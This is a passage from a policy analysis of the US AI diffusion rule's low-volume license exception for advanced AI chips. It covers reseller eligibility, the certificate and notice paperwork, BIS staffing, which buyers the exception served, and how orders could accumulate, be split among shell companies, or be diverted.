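| A South African reseller sends them from its warehouse | Doubtful, for the same reason |
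| A Kenyan reseller sells them from local stock | No, because the sale takes place within one country |

The doubtful cases depend on how much weight to give the rule's introduction. The US reseller in the table meets the wording of the regulation because it is itself an exporter and ships straight to the owner. BIS stated only in the introduction that the exception was not available for sales through distributors. But courts and agencies use introductions to interpret regulations, so a cautious reseller would still have hesitated to rely on the exception.

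A reseller might have avoided the problem by acting as an agent, finding the customer and arranging installation for a fee while the manufacturer sold and exported the servers directly to the hospital. But the manufacturer would then have had to check the hospital's ownership and take responsibility for the export. Some manufacturers might have decided that an order of 16 chips was not worth the extra work.

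BIS did not explain why it excluded distributors. One likely reason is that a seller dealing with a distributor may never learn who ends up with the chips. The annual limit also depended on linking each shipment to one owner, which is harder when a distributor buys in bulk and divides the stock among its customers. These concerns are reasonable, but the exclusion closed or cast doubt on a route that the smallest and least experienced buyers were likely to use.

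### Sales within a country

The diffusion rule required a license to send advanced chips across borders and to transfer them within a foreign country. Such a transfer generally means a change in who uses the chips or what they are used for. The small-order exception covered exports and reexports but not these transfers, so the Kenyan reseller in the table could not sell from local stock.

BIS let companies store chips abroad before selling them. Under the rule's exception for manufacturing and storage, a private company in Kenya could import advanced chips into a warehouse without a license if the chips were ultimately for customers outside Macau and the D:5 countries and the company kept records of what came in and went out. But it needed a license or another authorization to hand the chips over to a hospital in the same city. It might have been able to send them to a hospital in Uganda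 under the small-order exception, if BIS accepted a reseller as the reexporter.

Owners who wanted to resell chips faced the same odd result. Suppose a Chilean start-up buys 400 H100s under the exception and fails a year later. It could not use the exception to sell the chips to another Chilean company, but it could use it to sell them to a company in Peru, since that would be a reexport directly to a new owner, and the Peruvian company's limit would apply. Selling the chips would not restore any of the start-up's limit for the year in which it bought them, because BIS counted what an owner had received rather than what it still had.

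BIS's larger allowances, the country caps and the allocations for national validated end users, measured the computing power in place, so chips that a company lost, broke or sold no longer counted toward them. But under the small-order exception, if a university's new servers burned in a fire in March, they would still have counted toward its limit until January.

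## Filing the certificates and notices, and what they showed the government

A seller who had counted an order and checked the buyer did not need BIS's approval, but still had to collect and send some paperwork. This paperwork was the government's main source of information about small orders.

### The paperwork in order

The Bureau of Industry and Security set out four of the five steps in section 740.29. The third step, the export filing, came from the general export rules.

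1. Before using the exception, the seller obtained a signed certificate from the owner.
2. Before any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP, the seller notified BIS by email.
3. For goods leaving the United States, the seller filed the export electronically under license code C75.
4. Within 30 days after the shipment, the seller emailed BIS a copy of the certificate.
5. When the owner had received its full annual limit, the owner emailed BIS.

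The owner acknowledged in the certificate that certain goods would ship under the exception and described them in general terms, such as "boards" with a control-list number. It promised not to pass them to any use or user that Part 744 forbids, and certified that it had not yet received 26,900,000 TPP under the exception that year. The certificate did not have to include the number of chips, the delivery address, the owner's running total or its plans for the chips. If a Tier 1 owner was counting the chips toward an operator's limit, it did not have to name the operator in the certificate.

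BIS did not specify whether a seller needed a new certificate for each shipment. It called the certificate for the Tier 1 exception "one-time", but for small orders it tied the emailed copy to the date of each export, which suggests that each export needed a new certificate.

Sellers had to give advance notice of shipments of 203 or more H100s, since 202 come to 3,196,448 TPP, just below the threshold. BIS set no minimum notice period, so a seller could send the email an hour before shipping. The threshold applied to each shipment separately, so a seller could send 400 chips as two shipments of 200 without advance notice. A full year's allowance of 1,699 H100s would fit into nine shipments below the threshold.

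Sellers entered code C75 in the Automated Export System to show that they were relying on the small-order exception. According to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, the system would return an error if the seller entered the code with an ineligible country or type of goods. The notice mentions no field for TPP and no check against the annual limit. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Update to Automated Export System (AES) Appendix F* (2025) announced a revision to the code on 6 May, nine days before companies had to comply.

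Sellers also had to keep their records, normally for five years, so BIS could ask for more detail later.

### Where the rule's introduction and its text differed

BIS described a stronger certificate in the rule's introduction than it required in the regulation. In the introduction, the owner also had to certify that the new order would not take it over the annual limit. Suppose an owner had received 1,600 H100s that year and ordered 500 more. It could truthfully sign the certificate in the regulation, because its total so far was below 26,900,000 TPP. The sale would still break the limit, and the seller would not learn this from the certificate. A careful seller would have added the statement about the new order.

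The introduction and the regulation differ less on the advance notice. In the introduction, BIS required notice of shipments of "more than 3,200,000" TPP. In the regulation, it referred to any shipment "of 3,200,000", which presumably means that amount or more. The difference matters only for a shipment of exactly 3,200,000 TPP, a total that no number of H100s adds up to. BIS specified only in the regulation that the notice had to come before the shipment.

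On a literal reading, an owner could take its whole allowance of chips and never owe BIS its own notice. BIS required that notice once the owner had received "the maximum allowable 26,900,000 TPP", but 1,699 H100s come to 26,884,976 TPP, and the remaining 15,024 is too little for another. A full year's allowance of any other single chip in the earlier table also falls slightly short of the limit. However, BIS also wrote that the notice was due after the shipment that "exhausts" the limit, and an owner with no room for another chip has arguably exhausted it.

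### One buyer and three sellers

Suppose the rule had stayed in force and a Chilean company with no parent company had bought 150 H100s from US seller A, then 400 from seller B and then 1,149 from seller C, all in one year. Suppose also that each seller had sent its order in one shipment. The table shows what BIS would have received.

| Date | Event | What BIS received, and from whom |
|---|---|---|
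| 3 March | The company signs a certificate for A | Nothing |
| 10 March | A ships 150 chips (2,373,600 TPP) | Export filing from A |
| By 9 April | A's 30 days end | Copy of the first certificate from A |
| 2 June | The company signs a certificate for B | Advance notice from B |
| 3 June | B ships 400 chips (6,329,600 TPP) | Export filing from B |
| By 3 July | B's 30 days end | Copy of the second certificate from B |
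| 1 September | The company signs a certificate for C | Advance notice from C |
| 2 September | C ships 1,149 chips (18,181,776 TPP) | Export filing from C |
| 9 September | C's chips arrive | Possibly a "limit reached" notice from the company |
| By 2 October | C's 30 days end | Copy of the third certificate from C |

BIS could have learned of A's sale on 10 March only by looking for it in the export filings. A's email could arrive a month later and did not have to include the number of chips. If B and C gave quantities in their notices, the emails would have accounted for 1,549 of the 1,699 chips by October. An official who relied on the emails alone could have concluded that the company could still receive 150 more.

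If the company had instead ordered 1,249 chips from C, 100 too many, it could still have truthfully signed the certificate, and C could not have seen the other two sales. BIS would have had C's notice before the shipment, but to spot the problem it would have had to add up all three sales, perhaps within hours. Even if BIS had done so, the exception did not require C to wait for a reply.

### Why the records were hard to match

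Besides the buyer, only BIS could see all of a buyer's purchases. To add them up, it would have had to combine export filings with emails, and the two might not name the same company. An export filing normally names the company abroad that receives the goods, whereas the certificate named the ultimate parent. If an Indian group bought chips through subsidiaries in Kenya and Peru, BIS would have needed to know that all the companies belonged to the same group.

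Sales from one foreign country to another were even harder to track. The Automated Export System covers goods leaving the United States, so a server going from Taiwan to Brazil would have had no C75 filing. If the shipment was below 3,200,000 TPP, BIS might have received only the certificate, which did not show the quantity or destination.

For the country caps, BIS planned to keep a running total of licensed chips and publish updates on its website, but it did not describe a similar system for small orders. It told sellers to use the same subject line, "LPP Shipment", for the advance notice and the later copy of the certificate, so it could not have sorted these emails by subject line alone.

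The records would have been more useful once BIS suspected someone. An investigator could have collected a company's certificates, asked its sellers for invoices and calculated the true total. A false certificate would have been evidence against the buyer. BIS could also have sent someone to check that the chips were still there. It carried out 1,509 end-use checks in fiscal 2023, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), but that figure covers all the goods BIS controls and includes checks made before it issued a license.

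### How a license or a NAC notice compared

A license application gave BIS much more information. The seller had to submit a purchase order and the total TPP of each item, and file a separate application for each capped country. BIS would generally license no more than the quantity on the purchase order. It could check the parties against its internal watch lists, and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State could each recommend approval or denial.

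BIS also had a procedure between a license and the small-order exception, called License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). It covered powerful gaming chips and weaker data-center chips going to Tier 3 buyers, including those in China. The seller had to notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping, through the same electronic system used for license applications. The diffusion rule added questions about the buyer's earlier approvals and about any computing cluster the chips would join.

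| | Small-order exception | NAC | License |
|---|---|---|---|
| When BIS heard of a sale | Just before a large shipment, or up to 30 days after a small one | At least 25 days before | Before, and the seller waited for approval |
| Quantity | Not in the certificate | TPP of the chip and of any finished cluster | Purchase order and total TPP |
| Intended use | A promise to avoid forbidden uses | Whether the chips would join a cluster, and who would use it | Stated in the application |
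| Buyer's earlier purchases | A statement that it had not reached the limit | NAC and license approvals from the past 12 months | BIS's own license records |
| Review before shipment | None | BIS and other agencies | BIS and other agencies |

NAC applied to riskier destinations, so a stricter procedure was reasonable. But the small-order exception covered more powerful chips, and its main danger was that some of them would end up in those same destinations. The NAC questions about earlier approvals and clusters would have helped BIS notice a buyer that was accumulating chips, and BIS already had a form for those questions.

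More review would have delayed shipments. License applications took 62 days on average in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren of the Senate Banking Committee (2026). A buyer using the small-order exception could have received its chips as soon as it signed the certificate and the seller sent any advance notice.

### How much paperwork BIS expected

BIS estimated that the whole diffusion rule would add 800 submissions to its existing workload. That estimate covered license applications, paperwork for exceptions and export filings worldwide, with no separate figure for small orders. BIS also noted that license exceptions rarely require submissions, although the one for small orders required an email for every sale.

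BIS's estimate of 800 submissions looks low. The Chilean company's three purchases would have produced three certificates, two advance notices and three export filings, so 100 buyers like it would have accounted for the whole estimate. If the White House was right that the overwhelming majority of chip orders qualified for the exception, the number would probably have been much higher. If BIS's estimate was right, though, the matching problem would have been manageable, because one employee with a spreadsheet could have kept a running total for each buyer, at least for shipments whose size BIS knew.

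### BIS's staff and data systems

BIS already had trouble bringing its license records together. GAO found in June 2025 that BIS processed applications in one system and sent them to other agencies through another, which was classified. It kept its reports on foreign buyers on a separate classified website that few officials at those agencies could access. Some of those officials said they had recommended denying an application just to start the dispute process, because BIS would then share more information. BIS's 2025 budget request included $3.5 million to begin modernizing its systems. GAO did not study the small-order emails, but they would have been one more set of records outside the licensing system.

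Staffing had not kept up with the licensing work either. BIS's licensing and rulemaking arm had 217 positions in fiscal 2013 and 218 in fiscal 2024. Between 2013 and 2023, the number of applications it processed each year rose 53 percent, to 37,943. The enforcement arm grew from 171 positions to 247. BIS had not made a long-term staffing plan for the whole agency since 2016.

The agency then lost experienced people just as companies were preparing to comply with the rule. In March 2025, Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* reported that BIS was short of licensing officers and that at least three senior career officials had left or were due to leave. By April 2026, BIS had 101 fewer employees than in 2024, a fall of 19 percent, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a reprint of a Bloomberg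 article. At least 15 licensing officers had left. BIS could not have planned for these losses when it wrote the exception, but they would have made small orders harder to track in the rule's first year.

BIS's budget rose by 23 percent for fiscal 2026, mostly to pay for enforcement jobs. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* describes a budget request for 290 more special agents, 57 more enforcement analysts, and an increase in export control officers abroad from 25 to more than 65. Analysts could have matched certificates with export filings, and officers abroad could have visited buyers, but this expansion came too late for the small-order exception. More staff would also have helped only if senior officials acted on what they found. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, former Commerce officials allege that the department failed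 to act on evidence of chip smuggling.

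## Which buyers the exception was meant to protect

BIS asked for so little information about small orders because it expected most of the buyers to be harmless. In a January 2025 fact sheet, the White House said the overwhelming majority of chip orders fell under the limit and described orders from universities, medical institutions and research organizations as having "clearly innocuous purposes". Whether the exception protected such buyers depended on how many chips they needed, how they got them and what the law had required of them before.

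### The claim about most chip orders

The White House did not name the countries it had in mind or publish any figures with its claim, such as the number of chip orders or their usual size. BIS did not supply those figures in the rule either. The government may not have had them, because before 2025 only sales that needed a license produced an application. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast about the rule, Lennart Heim of the think tank RAND said that "data is needed" on how many chips were moving around the world. He asked whether other countries were buying AI chips, or whether most of the chips there belonged to American cloud companies.

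Chip makers were better placed to check how many orders were for fewer than 1,700 H100s. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members earn more than 99 percent of the US chip industry's revenue, complained in its comments to BIS that the rule was "uninformed by accurate data", but it did not report how many of its members' orders were that small.

BIS also did not analyze the rule's effect on small businesses. The Regulatory Flexibility Act often requires such an analysis, but BIS said the act did not apply because the agency could issue this rule without proposing it first. The analysis would have covered American firms rather than hospitals abroad, but it might have shown how many small resellers depended on small orders.

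The claim is plausible even without data, because few universities or hospitals spend enough on chips in a year to use up an allowance of 1,699 H100s. CSIS puts the price of 50,000 H100s at roughly $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each, and Heim gives about $30,000 for a data-center chip. At those prices, a full year's allowance would have cost $42 million to $51 million, not including networking, buildings or electricity.

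Most orders can be small even when most chips go to a few large buyers. Suppose sellers receive 1,000 orders in a year, 990 of them for 16 chips each and 10 for 10,000 chips each. Then 99 percent of the orders are under the limit, but they account for only 14 percent of the chips. The White House could therefore have been right about the share of orders under the limit even if most chips still needed a license or validated status.

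Some orders under 1,700 chips would not have qualified for the exception. It excluded sales through distributors, and a buyer that placed many small orders could use up its annual limit. The share of orders that could have qualified was therefore lower than the share under 1,700 chips, and perhaps much lower if small buyers mostly bought through distributors.

### A limit on quantity, whatever the purpose

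The White House mentioned universities and hospitals when it explained the exception, but BIS named no class of user in section 740.29 of the regulation and did not ask buyers to explain what they wanted the chips for. A cancer institute and a trading company founded the week before could each receive 1,699 H100s if they met the same conditions. BIS's press release accurately calls the provision a "low volume exception".

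BIS restricted users and purposes elsewhere in the diffusion rule. Its exception for chip manufacturing and storage covered only private companies and ruled out using the chips to train AI models. BIS could also have reserved the small-order exception for universities and hospitals, but it would have had to define those institutions across more than a hundred countries and rely on sellers to recognize them. That limit would also have excluded harmless buyers that fit no category, such as a start-up that forecasts crop yields.

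BIS in effect inferred from the small size of a purchase that the buyer was not developing an advanced model. Quantity is easier to check than purpose, but it is weak evidence of what a buyer intends.

Companies disagreed about whether the rule should depend on how chips were used. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, listed "a country approach rather than end-use approach" among the rule's good points in its *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Oracle executive Ken Glueck argued in *America Last?* (2025) that the government should instead decide which uses were dangerous and write a rule for those. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that the controls applied "regardless of use case or cluster size". That was true of the worldwide license requirement, but under the exception, whether a buyer needed a license depended on the quantity it received.

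### Universities and research centers

The table lists five machines that researchers in Tier 2 countries share, which give an idea of what the limit allowed. Two use Nvidia's A100. The other three use the GH200, which combines an H100-generation chip with a conventional processor and has about the same TPP as an H100.

| Machine | Country | AI chips | Approximate TPP | Share of one annual limit |
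|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karolina | Czechia | 576 A100s | 2.9 million | 11% |
| MeluXina | Luxembourg | 800 A100s | 4.0 million | 15% |
| Helios | Poland | 440 GH200s | 7.0 million | 26% |
| Shaheen III | Saudi Arabia | About 2,800 GH200s | 44 million | 165% |
| Alps | Switzerland | 10,752 GH200s | 170 million | 632% |

Most of these machines serve researchers from many institutions, so a single university would usually own fewer chips. A department that buys four H100 servers has 32 chips, less than 2 percent of the limit. Even Helios, a national machine, would have left room for another 1,259 H100s in the same year.

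If the exception applied to Saudi Arabia, King Abdullah University of Science and Technology could have bought a supercomputer the size of its Shaheen III by taking 1,699 chips in December and the rest in January.

Alps belongs to the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which is part of the university ETH Zurich. Buying it under the exception would have taken seven calendar years. The rule did not affect the chips already installed, but ETH would have needed another way to buy replacements. The same number of B200s would have totaled 387 million TPP, or 49 percent of Switzerland's country cap. With B300s, the share would have been 73 percent.

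The limit was also tighter for ordinary research centers than the table suggests, because a center that replaces an old machine expects a faster one. If Karolina's operators had replaced its 576 A100s with 576 B200s, they would have used 77 percent of a year's allowance. The same number of B300s would have exceeded it by 16 percent. A center of this size would therefore not have been "well below" the limit, though it could have bought fewer chips or spread the purchase over two years.

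The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a European Union body based in Luxembourg, helped pay for both Karolina and MeluXina. BIS set one limit for each owner, so if it had treated EuroHPC as the owner of the machines it funds, centers in several countries would have had to share 1,699 H100s a year. EuroHPC could not have used the unlimited Tier 1 exception, even for a machine in Germany, because that exception excluded owners headquartered in Luxembourg.

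### Hospitals and medical research

Hospitals rarely publish how many AI chips they own, so an estimate has to start from the tasks they would use the chips for. A model that reads X-rays or CT scans can often run on a single chip. One eight-chip server can run a large language model that drafts letters or summarizes patient records. A hospital that wants to do both and keep a spare might buy two servers, or 16 chips, for $400,000 to $480,000 at the prices above. The annual limit would have allowed 106 times that many H100s.

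Medical research needs more computing power, since it includes training models as well as running them. Two machines in Tier 1 countries, which did not need the exception, illustrate the upper end of that need. Nvidia built Cambridge-1 in Britain for health research with 640 A100s, which would use 12 percent of the limit. The Novo Nordisk Foundation paid for most of Denmark's Gefion, which researchers use for drug discovery, among other things. It has 1,528 H100s, or 90 percent of the limit. A research institute in Chile or India could have bought a copy of either machine in one year without a license.

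The size limit was therefore not a serious obstacle for medical buyers. The exclusion of distributors was more likely to affect them. Public hospitals also faced uncertainty over whether BIS would treat a government as the ultimate parent of every hospital it ran. If it did, those hospitals would have shared one limit, and after 106 of them had received two H100 servers each, the next would have needed a license.

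The White House seems to have expected some medical buyers to need licenses, since it said in the same fact sheet that the country cap would keep American technology available to "healthcare providers" and other local businesses. Those buyers would have competed with commercial data centers for what remained of the cap.

### Banks, manufacturers and cloud companies

Some companies use AI chips to support their main business, such as a bank detecting fraud or a manufacturer inspecting parts. Their need for chips grows with their own operations, and they can stop buying once they have enough. *U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips Severely Restrict Switzerland’s AI Potential*, by the Swiss technology policy group CH++, used 500 chips as an illustrative figure for each of Switzerland's 20 largest companies. A company that bought 500 H100s would have used 29 percent of its annual limit. The exception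 suited such companies well, as long as they bought directly and their subsidiaries did not all order at once.

A cloud company rents chips to others, so it needs more chips as it gains customers. Suppose a new company in Malaysia buys 1,699 H100s in its first year, the most the exception allows annually, and wants to double its computing power every year. In the second year it needs another 1,699, which is still within the limit. In the third year it needs 3,398, which is twice the limit.

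Malaysia's projects were already much larger than a year's allowance under the exception. CSIS describes a $4.3 billion partnership between Nvidia and the Malaysian conglomerate YTL to build supercomputers and AI cloud services. A year's allowance of H100s would have cost about 1 percent of that. CSIS also expected the country's data centers to reach about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027. An H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so the 212 servers that one owner could receive in a year would have used about 2 megawatts, less than a thousandth of that.

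Companies that outgrew the exception had to apply for a license or for status as a national validated end user. Licenses could run out quickly. Patel and colleagues calculate that one cloud company's cluster of about 13,000 GB300 chips, an investment on the order of $1 billion, could use up a country's entire cap. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that companies would apply early and for more than they needed, partly to keep chips from their competitors.

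Validated status allowed far more chips but was harder to get. Applicants had to meet 19 requirements and get approval from four government departments. CSIS points out that large American cloud companies had already done much of the necessary security and compliance work, while companies in Tier 2 often had not. On the ChinaTalk podcast, the analyst Jimmy Goodrich doubted that a small cloud supplier in Nepal would be approved, and asked whether such a company should be building an AI data center at all.

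The exception helped smaller cloud companies get started but did not cover their continued growth. A company that wanted 5,000 chips needed more than the exception allowed, but it was small for a process that BIS had designed around clusters of 40,000 or more. Its best option was a license, which depended on larger competitors leaving room under the cap.

This mattered to hospitals and banks too, because many of them rent computing power instead of buying chips. Glueck gave a national health system and a bank's checks for money laundering as examples of harmless uses that the rule would cover. His post does not mention the small-order exception, which would have made little difference to customers of a company like Oracle. Oracle owns and operates the chips in its cloud, so all those it placed in Tier 2 countries under the exception would have counted against one limit of 1,699 H100s a year.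 A hospital could easily use the exception to buy two servers, but if it rented them instead, it relied on its cloud provider to find another route.

Glueck argued that chips in a commercial cloud posed little danger because the provider knew where they were and what they were doing. Knowing a chip's location helps against smuggling, but it doesn't settle who should be allowed to rent the chip. His company, Oracle, also had a lot at stake. According to CSIS, it planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have put the company over the 7 percent ceiling for universal validated end users in a single Tier 2 country.

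### Whether the exception improved on earlier law

The White House's claim of an improvement over the status quo could be true only in countries where sellers already needed licenses before the rule. The table compares the two groups of Tier 2 countries for a buyer with no parent company or headquarters in Tier 3.

| Buyer's country | Before the diffusion rule | Under the small-order exception |
|---|---|---|
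| Brazil, India, Malaysia, Poland or Switzerland | No license, and no limit on quantity | Certificate and notice, up to 1,699 H100s a year |
| Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam or Kazakhstan | License or validated status | Certificate and notice up to the same limit, if the exception applied there |

Buyers in the rule's second tier of countries had the most to gain. According to Heim, under the earlier system Microsoft needed a license for each export to the Emirates, and the local technology company G42 needed another to import chips from the American firm Cerebras. He thought the officials who designed the rule knew that licensing was underfunded and wanted to focus on large data centers. Under the exception, a Saudi university that ordered 50 chips would not have had to wait for a license.

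CSIS and Patel et al. both noted that the exception loosened controls for parts of the Middle East and Central Asia. Patel et al. called this ironic because the rule as a whole tightened controls on AI chips. But this loosening depended on BIS resolving the conflict with section 740.2.

For a hospital in Brazil, the exception was better than a license but worse than the law it replaced. It added only a few hours of paperwork, which is little for a $400,000 sale. BIS's standard estimates allow 1.5 hours for a submission under a license exception, about 30 minutes for a license application and 3 minutes for an export filing. These are averages across many kinds of goods and may not cover the time a seller spends tracing a buyer's ownership. They suggest that the exception saved buyers weeks of waiting but did not save sellers much work.

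BIS removed chips in category 3A001.z from an older exception that let sellers send low-value shipments to many countries without a license. It did this so that sellers could not avoid the new volume limits and certificates. Few buyers of AI chips would have noticed, because the older exception covered shipments worth at most a few thousand dollars, well below the price of one H100.

The exception was a large concession to small buyers throughout Tier 2 when compared with BIS's decision to require a license for every advanced AI chip, rather than with the status quo. But the same rule had created the requirement that the exception spared them. Defenders of the rule could fairly argue that small buyers would keep their access to chips, but not that the rule didn't affect them.

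### What companies and foreign governments said

The Semiconductor Industry Association made three objections to the small-order exception in its comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on the diffusion rule.

The association first argued that the limit was already out of date. Some of its members had seen the total processing performance (TPP) of their products rise almost fourfold in two years, and they expected future products to double or triple it again. A fixed limit, the association said, would soon restrict the ordinary data centers that the exception was supposed to leave alone. This argument is strong for research centers and growing companies, but weaker for a hospital whose needs stay the same.

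Newer chips are a practical problem for small buyers because manufacturers sell them in larger units. Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72 chips. By CSIS's figures, one rack is about 4.3 million TPP, which is above the threshold for advance notice to BIS. Even a company buying the smallest rack on offer would have had to follow the procedure for a large shipment, and it could have received only six racks a year.

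The association also objected to the definition of "ultimate consignee", which differed from the one exporters used everywhere else in the regulations, and expected it to confuse compliance staff. The complaint was reasonable, since a seller that applied the usual definition could have mistakenly given each subsidiary its own limit.

The third concerned distributors. The association accepted that BIS wanted sellers to know who would end up with the chips, but argued that manufacturers usually knew this even when a distributor made the sale. Data-center equipment is complicated, so the manufacturer has to ask about the customer's network, power supply and intended use before recommending products. Excluding these sales would produce license applications that neither industry nor BIS needed. The argument is most convincing for large, custom-built systems, because a manufacturer is less likely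 to know about a hospital that buys two standard servers from a reseller's stock.

Not every company objected to the provision. TechNet told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to keep the rule's positive aspects, including "more flexibility on small purchases." The phrase suggests that TechNet's members valued the exception, though it could also mean that they wanted a more generous one. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the American AI developer Anthropic strongly supports the rule and asks the government to strengthen it.

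Heim was unsure how much weight to give the complaints. He said companies might have been describing real losses, or might have seen the change of administration as a chance to kill the rule. Whatever the association's motives, anyone can check its three objections against the regulation. Its broader claim that the rule threatened the industry's long-term competitive position is harder to test, particularly for small orders, because the association did not estimate the sales its members would lose.

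Public criticism in Switzerland focused on the country cap. CH++ converted the cap to about 16,500 chips a year and calculated that 20 companies with 500 chips each would use 60 percent of it. But if those companies were independent and bought H100s or B200s directly, they could have used the exception, and their chips would not have counted toward the cap. With B300s, each company would have been two chips over the exception's limit and would have needed a license for those two.

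ETH Zurich relies heavily on Nvidia's chips, and the exception could not cover a machine like Alps, which needs several times the annual limit. *Fewer AI chips for Switzerland*, an article from the Swiss electronics retailer Digitec, reports that the Swiss economics minister, Guy Parmelin, called the restrictions an own goal for the United States because research at ETH leads to innovations that Americans use.

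Other governments had reasons to resent the rule even if their hospitals and universities could still buy chips. CSIS expected bitterness in Poland and the Baltic states, NATO members that had strongly supported American security policy but were placed in Tier 2. It also rejected the argument that these countries had little need for large clusters because few of them were serious competitors in AI, arguing that telling a country it is unlikely to succeed is different from forbidding it to try.

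## How many small orders could add up

The conditions of the small-order exception applied to each owner separately. Several critics worried about how many chips many owners could receive in total, and some called the exception a loophole. "Loophole" can refer to three different problems, which this section calls lawful accumulation, splitting and diversion.

In lawful accumulation, many independent buyers in one country each stay within the annual limit but together receive more chips than the country cap allows. In splitting, one buyer poses as several, usually through shell companies, to get several annual limits. In diversion, a buyer that qualifies for the exception passes its chips to a user the rules forbid.

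| Requirement | Lawful accumulation | Splitting | Diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annual limit per ultimate parent | Respected | Broken once the hidden owner's total passes the limit | Respected |
| No parent company in Tier 3 | Respected | Broken if the hidden owner has its headquarters there | Respected by the first buyer |
| Direct delivery to the owner | Respected | Respected only if the hidden owner legally owns the shell companies | Respected, unless the buyer always meant to resell |
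| Truthful certificate | Respected | Broken, because the wrong company signs | Promise broken if Part 744 forbids the new user |
| License for a later transfer | Not needed | Broken if the shell companies hand over their chips | Broken |

Gaps in the certificate would have made both kinds of cheating harder to prove. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not require a buyer to state who owned it or where its parent had its headquarters. A shell company would have signed as the "ultimate consignee", and an investigator could have proved this false only by applying the term's definition, which is elsewhere in section 740.29. The definition doesn't settle whether a person can be an "ultimate parent entity". If one investor directly owned five companies, each might have had its own limit.

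The buyer's promise about resale was also narrow, since it covered only the uses and users that Part 744 forbids. BIS added a promise to the certificate for the Tier 1 exception that buyers would not pass chips to any company based outside Tier 1. A small buyer that resold its chips to an ordinary Chinese software company would have needed a license, but it might not have broken its promise.

Splitting and diversion can overlap. In CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, Fang-Wei Lin and Barath Harithas describe a buyer that has used up its own limit and gets another company to order chips for it. The other company could be a real business with no connection to the buyer. Every eligible company had an allowance of 1,699 H100s a year, even if it had no use for AI chips, and some might have been willing to sell their allowance.

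### How quickly small orders could pass a country's cap

BIS did not limit the total that all buyers in a country could receive under the exception. The country cap for 2025 to 2027 was 790,000,000 TPP, or 29.4 times the annual limit for one owner. Thirty owners that each received the full limit would have received about 807,000,000 TPP in one year, which is more than the three-year country cap. Ten owners that each received the full limit every year would have reached the same total by 2027.

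The table makes the same comparison for a country that doubled its cap through an agreement with the United States and for a single national validated end user.

| Allowance | TPP | Full annual limits needed to exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 30 |
| Doubled country cap | 1,580,000,000 | 59 |
| One national validated end user, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 24 |
| One national validated end user, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 189 |

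Honest buyers would rarely have reached these totals, because most would have bought far less than the limit. It would take 3,121 hospitals buying two eight-chip H100 servers each to exceed the cap, or 100 companies buying 500 H100s each. Small orders were most likely to add up to this much in a large country with many growing cloud companies.

The rule crudely set the same cap for India as for Luxembourg. The exception partly made up for this, because a country with more independent companies and universities could lawfully receive more chips through small orders.

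How much lawful accumulation matters depends on the purpose of the cap. BIS said the cap was meant to limit the risk of diversion and to encourage buyers to seek validated status. CSIS similarly interprets the caps as a way to reduce the surplus of chips that could eventually reach China. Small orders outside the cap would have added to that surplus. But 50,000 chips spread among thousands of hospitals and companies do not form a cluster that can train an advanced model, and collecting them would take thousands of separate thefts or illegal sales.

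### How many limits a large cluster would take

Splitting is more dangerous because one organization ends up with all the chips. By the earlier estimate, one annual limit of H100s could perform about 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations in a 90-day training run. Reaching BIS's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in that time would take 20 limits, or 33,980 chips. A longer run or 8-bit arithmetic would reduce the number of chips needed.

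| Length of run | Arithmetic | Annual limits needed | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 16-bit | 20 | 33,980 |
| 90 days | 8-bit | 10 | 16,990 |
| One year | 16-bit | 5 | 8,495 |
| One year | 8-bit | 3 | 5,097 |

Ten companies would have been enough for 20 limits, because each could have used one in December and another in January. However, the table assumes that a large cluster runs as efficiently as a small one, at 40 percent of the chips' advertised speed. At 30 percent, the 90-day run in 16-bit arithmetic would need 26 limits.

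At $25,000 to $30,000 each, 33,980 H100s would cost between $850 million and $1 billion. The servers would draw more than 40 megawatts, not counting cooling. Only a government or a large company could pay for such a project, but those were the buyers that most concerned BIS.

Independent companies might also have built such a cluster openly. BIS did not specify in section 740.29 where owners had to keep their chips, so 20 companies could perhaps have installed their servers in one data center and trained a model together. Handing control to a single operator after delivery could have counted as a transfer within the country, which the exception did not cover. BIS also claimed authority over the weights of any unpublished model trained on such chips with more than 10²⁶ operations, even outside the United States. The companies would have needed a license to send the weights abroad, though a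 smuggler would have ignored this.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations matters only for the most advanced models. The chips allowed under one annual limit could have trained DeepSeek's V3, and a military laboratory might have gotten enough chips from a single qualifying buyer that diverted them, without splitting the order among several buyers.

### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic supported the diffusion rule as a whole but raised this problem in its April 2025 comments to BIS. It objected that orders below 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, could proceed without review and did not count against the caps "regardless of the purchaser". The company accepted that the exception served legitimate commercial purposes but argued that it also created smuggling risks, and asked BIS to lower the limit.

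Anthropic explained the risk more fully the next day in a blog post, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), warning that people could make "multiple purchases just under this limit to avoid scrutiny". Because the limit was annual, a smuggler making several such purchases in a year would have needed a different owner on paper for each.

Elsewhere in its letter, Anthropic says that Chinese firms set up shell companies in third countries "at a rapid pace" and take advantage of US regulators' limited capacity. It gives this as a reason to require licenses worldwide. But the exception would have weakened that safeguard, because a shell company would have needed a license to buy 10,000 H100s but not to buy 1,699. The objection is therefore sound if it refers to splitting large orders into small ones, although Anthropic did not estimate how often this would happen. Anthropic also competes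 with Chinese AI developers, so it stood to benefit from tighter controls.

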